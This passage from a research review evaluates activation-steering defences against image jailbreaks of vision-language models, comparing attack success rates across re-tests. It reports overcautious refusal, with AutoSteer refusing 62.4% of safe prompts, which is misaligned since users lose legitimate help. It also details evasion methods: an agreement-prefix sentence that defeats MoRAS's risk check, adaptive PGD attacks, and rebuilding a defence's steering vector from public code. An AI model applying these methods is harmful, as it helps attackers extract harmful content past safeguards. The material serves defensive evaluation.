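On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AutoSteer showed nearly the opposite pattern, stopping most SPA-VL attacks but hardly any FigStep attacks. Some of its apparent success comes from a general tendency to refuse. It refused 62.4% of the safe written prompts in XSTest, compared with 4.0% for the undefended model, 5.4% for ASTRA and 7.2% for MoRAS.

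MoRAS had the lowest ASR in most comparisons, although its designers chose the tests. Its highest ASR was 14.3%, for perturbed images on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This fits the concern that an optimised image may mislead the model when it writes the description that MoRAS relies on. MoRAS kept the rate below 5% on the other four models. It builds its representation of a typical refusal from a set of harmful requests, and replacing these with requests from two other collections changed each ASR on LLaVA-1.5-7B by less than two points.

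Most of this protection comes from the prompt. When Park and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the image description and safety instruction for every question, without risk scores or steering, the ASR was 7.1% on SPA-VL and 2.8% on FigStep, as good as with the full method. The MM-Vet score fell to 28.6, and adding the gate and steering brought it back to 30.5. SafeSteer's component tests showed the same pattern.

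MoRAS blocked far fewer attacks when Park and colleagues added a fixed sentence to the *MM-SafetyBench* prompts, telling the model to start its answer with agreement. Its ASR on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 2.6% to 28.9%, while the undefended rate rose only from 40.1% to 44.2%. MoRAS estimates risk from the first three words or word fragments of a trial answer, so if the added sentence makes that answer start with agreement, the input probably looks harmless and receives little steering. ASTRA did worse, with an ASR of 41.5%, only slightly below the undefended rate.

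### The cost to ordinary questions

In the re-tests, scores on ordinary questions fell by more than the roughly two points ASTRA's designers reported. Zeng and colleagues found that ASTRA lowered the MM-Vet score by 2.5 to 3.6 points on all three models in their tests. Park and colleagues found losses of 0.8 to 2.3 points on three models, but 8.6 on Qwen-VL-Chat and 15.7 on LLaVA-OneVision.

The two large losses came with very strong steering. For both models, the search selected layer 12 and α = 50, while ASTRA's designers used 5 to 15. At α = 50, a cosine of 0.02 shifts the activation by its own length, and chance alone can produce cosines of about that size, so the drop in MM-Vet scores is not surprising. Giving more weight to usefulness in the search would probably have led to a weaker setting and a higher ASR.

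The losses often occur mainly on questions that require reading text in the image. ASTRA lowered this part of the MM-Vet score in all three tests by Zeng and colleagues and in four of the five by Park and colleagues. One possible cause is ASTRA's narrow calibration set, which contains no questions about signs or documents.

Some *FigStep* attacks may fail against ASTRA because steering makes the model worse at using printed text, not because it makes the model less willing to help with harm. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score for reading text fell from 26.9 to 18.5, while the score for recognising objects rose slightly. Printing harmless requests in the *FigStep* layout would test this explanation. If the defended model ignored those as well, the low ASR would partly reflect poor reading.

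### Why the re-tests disagree

*MM-SafetyBench* offers the best comparison because several groups used it to test ASTRA on related models. The table gives the ASR in percent. The results for all formats are averages over the generated picture, the printed words and the two combined.

| Tested by | Model | Image format | No defence | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Picture with words | 55.0 | 25.0 |
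| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Picture with words | 41.0 | 22.9 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Picture with words | 40.1 | 27.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | All formats | 32.1 | 13.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | All formats | 57.3 | 13.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | MiniGPT-4-13B | All formats | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues | MiniGPT-4-7B | All formats | 22.9 | 20.0 |

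The two groups' results for LLaVA-1.5 agree fairly well when ASTRA is active, even though their undefended rates differ widely. The exact match at 13.3% is partly luck, because the groups used different harm categories and judges. Their results disagree mainly on MiniGPT-4. Its two versions differ in language model as well as size, with the smaller one using Llama 2, so a vector and strength that suit one version may not suit the other.

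The choice of judge also affects the measured success rates. GPT-4o classified 97.5% of *FigStep* attacks on the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B as successful in the test by Zeng and colleagues, while MD-Judge classified 59.3% as successful in the test by Park and colleagues. The two tests also used different requests, so the gap is not due to the judge alone. Neither group used the HarmBench classifier that produced ASTRA's original scores.

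Differences between implementations may matter too. Zeng and colleagues found that ASTRA increased the time LLaVA-1.5 took to answer an MM-Vet question from 1.71 to 2.52 seconds. Wang and colleagues measured an increase of only about 0.01 milliseconds per token on the larger version of the same model. ASTRA's extra arithmetic cannot account for a 47% increase, so the re-test by Zeng and colleagues must have involved slower code or longer answers.

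Developers of rival defences ran all these re-tests, and they benefit if ASTRA looks weak. ASTRA's designers had the same incentive when they tested earlier methods. The most credible weaknesses are those that more than one group found or that remained after a search for better settings. ASTRA's incomplete protection against structured attacks meets that standard, and so does its failure on JOOD, which appeared on all five models with both tuned and original settings. Only one group has reported ASTRA's near-total failure on MiniGPT-4-7B, so that result needs another test.

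### The age of the models

These tests cover seven open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters each. MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat date from 2023, and InternLM-XComposer-2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL from 2024. The newest, Qwen2.5-VL, is nearly two years old, with a technical report from February 2025.

A steering vector is specific to one model's activation space, so a defender must build and tune a new one for each newer model. The MiniGPT-4 results show that success on one version does not guarantee success on another. Newer models may also need larger tests. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-VL refused all 40 plain requests, and five of the seven attacks on it succeeded 10 times or fewer. With so few successes to prevent, a set of 40 prompts can reveal a complete failure like the one SCANS had on UMK, but it can't reliably rank defences whose results differ by two or three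 prompts.

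## Tests in which the attacker knows the defence

In the tests on familiar and unseen attacks, the attacker did not account for the defence. An adaptive attack is harder to withstand because the attacker optimises the image to produce a harmful answer despite the steering. A defence can stop every ordinary attack and still fail against an adaptive one if it only blocks the methods that ordinary attacks use.

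### Lessons from image classification

Researchers learned to insist on adaptive attacks while studying image classifiers, which small pixel changes can trick into giving the wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were of little or no use to the attacker's optimiser. Attacks adapted to each defence completely defeated six of these seven and partly defeated the other.

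A binary gate can make PGD fail even when a nearby image would succeed. Suppose the gate opens when a risk score reaches 0.5, and an attack image scores 0.6. A slight change to one pixel might lower the score to 0.599, but the gate stays open and the answer stays the same. The gate's output has a gradient of zero, which gives PGD no information about whether a lower score would help. The low attack success rate (ASR) then reflects a weakness of the optimiser and is little evidence that the defence is strong.

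Two years later, most designers of new defences tested them against adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried such tests. How much an adaptive test shows about a defence therefore depends on how much effort goes into the attack.

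*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to language models by re-testing 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). The attackers could use gradients, reinforcement learning, random search or human testers, and they tuned their approach to each defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. These were text attacks, so the figures don't carry over directly to images. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in defences that monitor a text model's activations.

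### ASTRA's own test

Wang and colleagues run an adaptive test on all three of their models and report the results in full. The attacker has the model's weights, the steering vector v, the calibration activation h₀ and the steering strength α, and uses PGD to make 30 images that target the defended model.

The table gives the ASR in percent for Jailbreak attacks. The unaware attacker optimises images against the undefended model, while the knowing attacker optimises them against the model with ASTRA.

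| Model | Defence and attacker | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | No defence | 44.55 | 47.27 | 49.09 | 53.64 |
| | ASTRA, unaware attacker | 9.09 | 13.18 | 15.46 | 9.09 |
| | ASTRA, knowing attacker | 13.64 | 13.64 | 24.55 | 22.73 |
| Qwen2-VL | No defence | 67.27 | 70.46 | 71.82 | 76.36 |
| | ASTRA, unaware attacker | 6.06 | 5.00 | 18.18 | 15.45 |
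| | ASTRA, knowing attacker | 58.16 | 60.00 | 59.09 | 69.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | No defence | 51.82 | 56.36 | 55.45 | 53.64 |
| | ASTRA, unaware attacker | 4.55 | 10.91 | 13.64 | 12.43 |
| | ASTRA, knowing attacker | 30.00 | 34.55 | 32.73 | 32.73 |

On Qwen2-VL, ASTRA loses most of its protection when the attacker knows the defence. At ε = 16/255, it lowers the ASR by 61 points against an attacker who doesn't know the defence but by only 9 against one who does, about 15% of the original effect. At the other budgets it keeps between 12% and 24%. With 110 prompts, a 9-point difference is only 1.4 standard errors, so that difference alone could be due to chance. But at all four budgets, the attacker who knows the defence does worse than one facing no defence, by 10 points on average, so ASTRA probably still has a small effect.

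LLaVA-1.5 keeps about half of the protection at every budget. MiniGPT-4 keeps between 69% and 99%, and at 16/255 an attacker who knows the defence succeeds on only about five more prompts than one who doesn't, which could easily be chance. MiniGPT-4's loss of protection is clearer for unconstrained attacks, where the number of successes rises from 10 to 25.

The paper's summary of these results is more favourable than the table. The main text says that ASTRA continues to provide robust protection "in most cases" and presents it as a practical and resilient defence for real-world use. If robust means keeping at least half of the reduction, the claim holds for 6 of the 12 Jailbreak results, and for a majority, 14 of 24, when the Toxicity results are included. The failures are concentrated in particular models. With ASTRA deployed on Qwen2-VL, attacks would still succeed on about three requests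 in five, however well the defence works on MiniGPT-4. The caption of the results table makes a safer claim, that ASTRA still does noticeably better than no defence.

### Better results for toxicity

The attacker who knew the defence was less successful at making the models write abusive text. The next table gives the average toxicity score across the four budgets, in percent. The first column gives the score for the undefended model with an ordinary photograph.

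| Model | Ordinary photograph | Attack, no defence | ASTRA, unaware attacker | ASTRA, knowing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.7 | 48.8 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.5 | 52.8 | 5.9 | 17.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.0 | 84.8 | 34.8 | 65.1 |

Under the adaptive attack, ASTRA keeps about three-quarters of its effect on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL, and about 39% on LLaVA-1.5. At every budget, each defended model scores lower under this attack than the undefended model does with an ordinary photograph.

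Qwen2-VL has one of the best results for toxicity and by far the worst for harmful instructions, although the layer and steering strength are the same in both tests. The toxicity prompts may partly explain the difference, because ASTRA can lower the toxicity score just by stopping the model from continuing a provocative sentence. To raise that score, an attacker has to get the model to write fluent abuse, which takes more than weakening ASTRA's correction.

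The good Jailbreak results on MiniGPT-4 have no equivalent explanation, because Wang and colleagues do not report how often the defended model complies when shown an ordinary photograph. The attacker who knew the defence never got the defended model to comply more often than the undefended model does with such a photograph. If the defended model's unreported rate were also around 14%, the attack at 16/255 would have had no effect, which would suggest either a very strong defence or a failed optimiser.

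### NullSteer on one model

Zhu and colleagues follow the same design for NullSteer, but their main text and supplement show adaptive results only for MiniGPT-4, the model on which ASTRA held up best. At ε = 64/255, they report an ASR of 19.3% for an attacker who knows the defence, compared with 13.58% for one who doesn't and 49.1% with no defence. NullSteer therefore keeps about 84% of its reduction in ASR when the attacker knows about it. ASTRA's published figure for an attacker who knows the defence is 24.55%. The two defences differ by about five points, or roughly one standard error, so the test doesn't show that either is stronger.

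Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that NullSteer is robust "under the most challenging white-box setting", meaning one in which the attacker can see inside the model. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. They tested NullSteer on Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 in other experiments, but they didn't test it on Qwen2-VL against an attacker who knows the defence. That would have been the obvious test of whether NullSteer fixes ASTRA's main weakness. NullSteer's null-space proof can't replace that test, because it guarantees only that the defence leaves certain activations unchanged.

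It is also unclear what the attacker knew, because the description lists steering vectors and coefficients, which fits ASTRA better than NullSteer. NullSteer applies a fitted matrix and a projection, so an attacker who optimised without them would not have been attacking the actual defence.

### The other defences

Zeng and colleagues say they tested SafeSteer against adaptive attacks and refer to an appendix for details. The main text gives no success rate or description of what the attacker knew, so the prominent claims about SafeSteer's robustness rest on the eight standard attack types. An adaptive result would be especially useful here because an attacker who fooled SafeSteer's classifier might succeed more often against the defended model than against the undefended one.

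Fu and colleagues do not describe any of their tests of CARE as targeting the defended model. They instead use Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM, which they call stronger and more automated procedures. At ε = 16/255 on Qwen2.5-VL, CARE lowered the ASR for Jailbreak images from 60.63% to 11.17% under Auto-PGD and from 76.66% to 14.94% under MI-FGSM. They take these results as further evidence of robustness, but a better optimiser does not make an attack adaptive. If the attack optimises against the undefended model, its images are not optimised to get past CARE.

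Park and colleagues' evaluation of MoRAS includes what they call a white-box setting, in which the attacker has access to the model's weights and uses gradients to optimise images. They combine the attack from Qi and colleagues with 200 harmful prompts, and nothing in their description suggests that the optimiser took account of MoRAS's written image description, risk score or steering. The test closest to a targeted attack used the fixed sentence asking the model to begin with agreement, which sharply weakened MoRAS. That sentence comes from earlier research on text attacks and was not tuned to MoRAS, so an attacker who did tune the prompt could presumably do at least as well.

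Park and colleagues test AutoSteer as a competing defence, and Fu and colleagues test SPO-VLM. Neither group describes an attack aimed at those defences, so a low ASR in either comparison is evidence only about attackers who don't know the defence.

### What a stronger test would need

ASTRA's test is the most complete of these. An attacker who knew the defence did serious damage on Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and a stronger attack could only have made those results worse. The favourable results, mainly on MiniGPT-4, might not hold against a stronger attack.

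The attack's objective should cover the whole defence, including the gate that decides whether to intervene, and not only the underlying model's answer. Wang and colleagues say that their images specifically target the defended model, which suggests that the steering was active during the optimisation, but they do not write out the objective or report the gate's readings. On Qwen2-VL, successful images may have produced small cosines, so that ASTRA barely steered, or the steering may have been as strong as before but no longer changed the answer. A defender would improve the gate in the first case and the steering direction in the second.

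Evaluators also need to check that the gradients are informative, which is harder for some designs than others. ASTRA's push grows smoothly once the cosine is positive, so its gradient should usually be usable. AutoSteer's threshold causes the problem in the binary example. MoRAS relies on a written description of the image, and ordinary gradients don't pass through a choice of words, so a plain PGD attack might fail against MoRAS even if it is unsafe. Gradients may be uninformative if an attack without them beats one that uses them, or if the defended model resists even when the attacker can change pixels without limit.

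That second sign needs careful interpretation for jailbreaks. An unconstrained attack on an image classifier should succeed nearly every time, but the unconstrained images here succeeded on only 54% to 76% of requests even without a defence. For the Jailbreak setup, Wang and colleagues optimised images on 831 harmful instructions and tested them on different ones. This is a fair model of an attacker who wants one reusable image. An attacker with a single request could optimise an image for it, and would probably succeed more often.

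A larger budget should also never make the attack less effective, because every image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255. Yet on Qwen2-VL, the toxicity score for an attacker who knows the defence falls from 24.56% at 16/255 to 9.27% at 64/255. In image classification, such a drop would suggest that the attacker's optimisation had failed. Here, the steering vector could also explain it, because ASTRA's main experiments use a different vector for each budget, and the one built from stronger attacks may be better at suppressing toxic text. Testing the same vector against each budget would show which explanation is right.

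More steps may help the attacker, although the 2,500 that Wang and colleagues describe are not obviously too few, and are a lot by the standards of image classification. Their step size was 1/255 on MiniGPT-4 and 1/1020 on the other two models. Even at the smaller size, a pixel can move from its original value to the 16/255 limit in 64 steps. A plot of the attacker's objective over time would show whether the attack was still improving when it stopped.

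PGD can get stuck, so an evaluator should run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result for each request. ASTRA's test pairs each prompt with one image chosen at random from the 30, so it does not measure the attacker's best result. A real attacker could find out which images work best, or try several. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 13.64% of the time, as on MiniGPT-4 at 16/255, five attempts would succeed at least once on 52% of requests. Attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower than 52% but still higher than 13.64%.

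The strongest evaluations would also include attacks that don't use gradients. Without knowing v or h₀, a person could revise an image containing printed text, read the model's reply and try again. None of the results reported for ASTRA, NullSteer, CARE or MoRAS come from an attacker who learns from the defended model's replies in this way. Structured attacks were already among ASTRA's weak points when the attacker did not try to adapt.

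### Is full knowledge realistic?

Wang and colleagues describe their adaptive setting as "strong (often unrealistic)". They have a point, because a company that hosts a model can keep its steering vector, calibration activation and steering strength private, and most people who try to jailbreak a model probably reuse an attack they found elsewhere. For those people, the results from tests in which the attacker doesn't know the defence are a better guide. A defence that stops most casual misuse is worth having even if an expert can defeat it.

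The objection is weaker for open-weight models, and all three models in ASTRA's test are open. The attacker already has the weights, so the only secrets are v, h₀ and α. The paper gives the layer, the number of images, the calibration question and the values of α, and its code is public. An attacker who suspects that a service uses ASTRA could build a vector by the same procedure.

That vector might be similar to the defender's, though not identical. Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA's performance on LLaVA-1.5 levels off after a modest number of adversarial images. This suggests that different samples of images produce nearly the same direction, although equal performance does not prove it. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows the design of a system, and they rely on a secret key that they can change if it leaks. A steering vector makes a poor key because it depends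 mostly on the model and the procedure, so a defender who rebuilt it after a leak might get nearly the same one.

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the steering off. Steering therefore protects against misuse only when somebody else controls the model, for example when a company offers an open model through a website. The attacker can then study a copy of the model but cannot change the one the company runs.

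An attacker has no copy of a closed model to study and has to hope that an image made for another model will transfer. Tests by Qi and colleagues showed that perturbation attacks often don't transfer well. In *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found little or no transfer between most of the open VLMs they tested. The exceptions were very closely related models, such as different training stages of the same one. These results support Wang and colleagues where the model is secret, but much less so where a company hosts a public model or a lightly modified version of one.

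Computing time is not much of a barrier either. At the speed Park and colleagues measured, making one adversarial image takes about half an hour on a single high-end graphics processor. Attacking the defended model should take about as long, because ASTRA adds little computation.

The most useful missing experiment would test an attacker who knows more than Wang and colleagues' unaware attacker but less than the one who had the defence's real values. This attacker would have the model's weights and know that the defender uses ASTRA, but would have to build a separate vector from different photographs, estimate h₀ and guess α. If the resulting images worked nearly as well as those made with the real values, keeping the settings secret would add almost no protection. If they worked no better than the unaware attacker's images, a hosting company could reasonably rely on the 6% figure for Qwen2-VL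 at ε = 16/255 rather than the 58% one, at least until its settings leaked.
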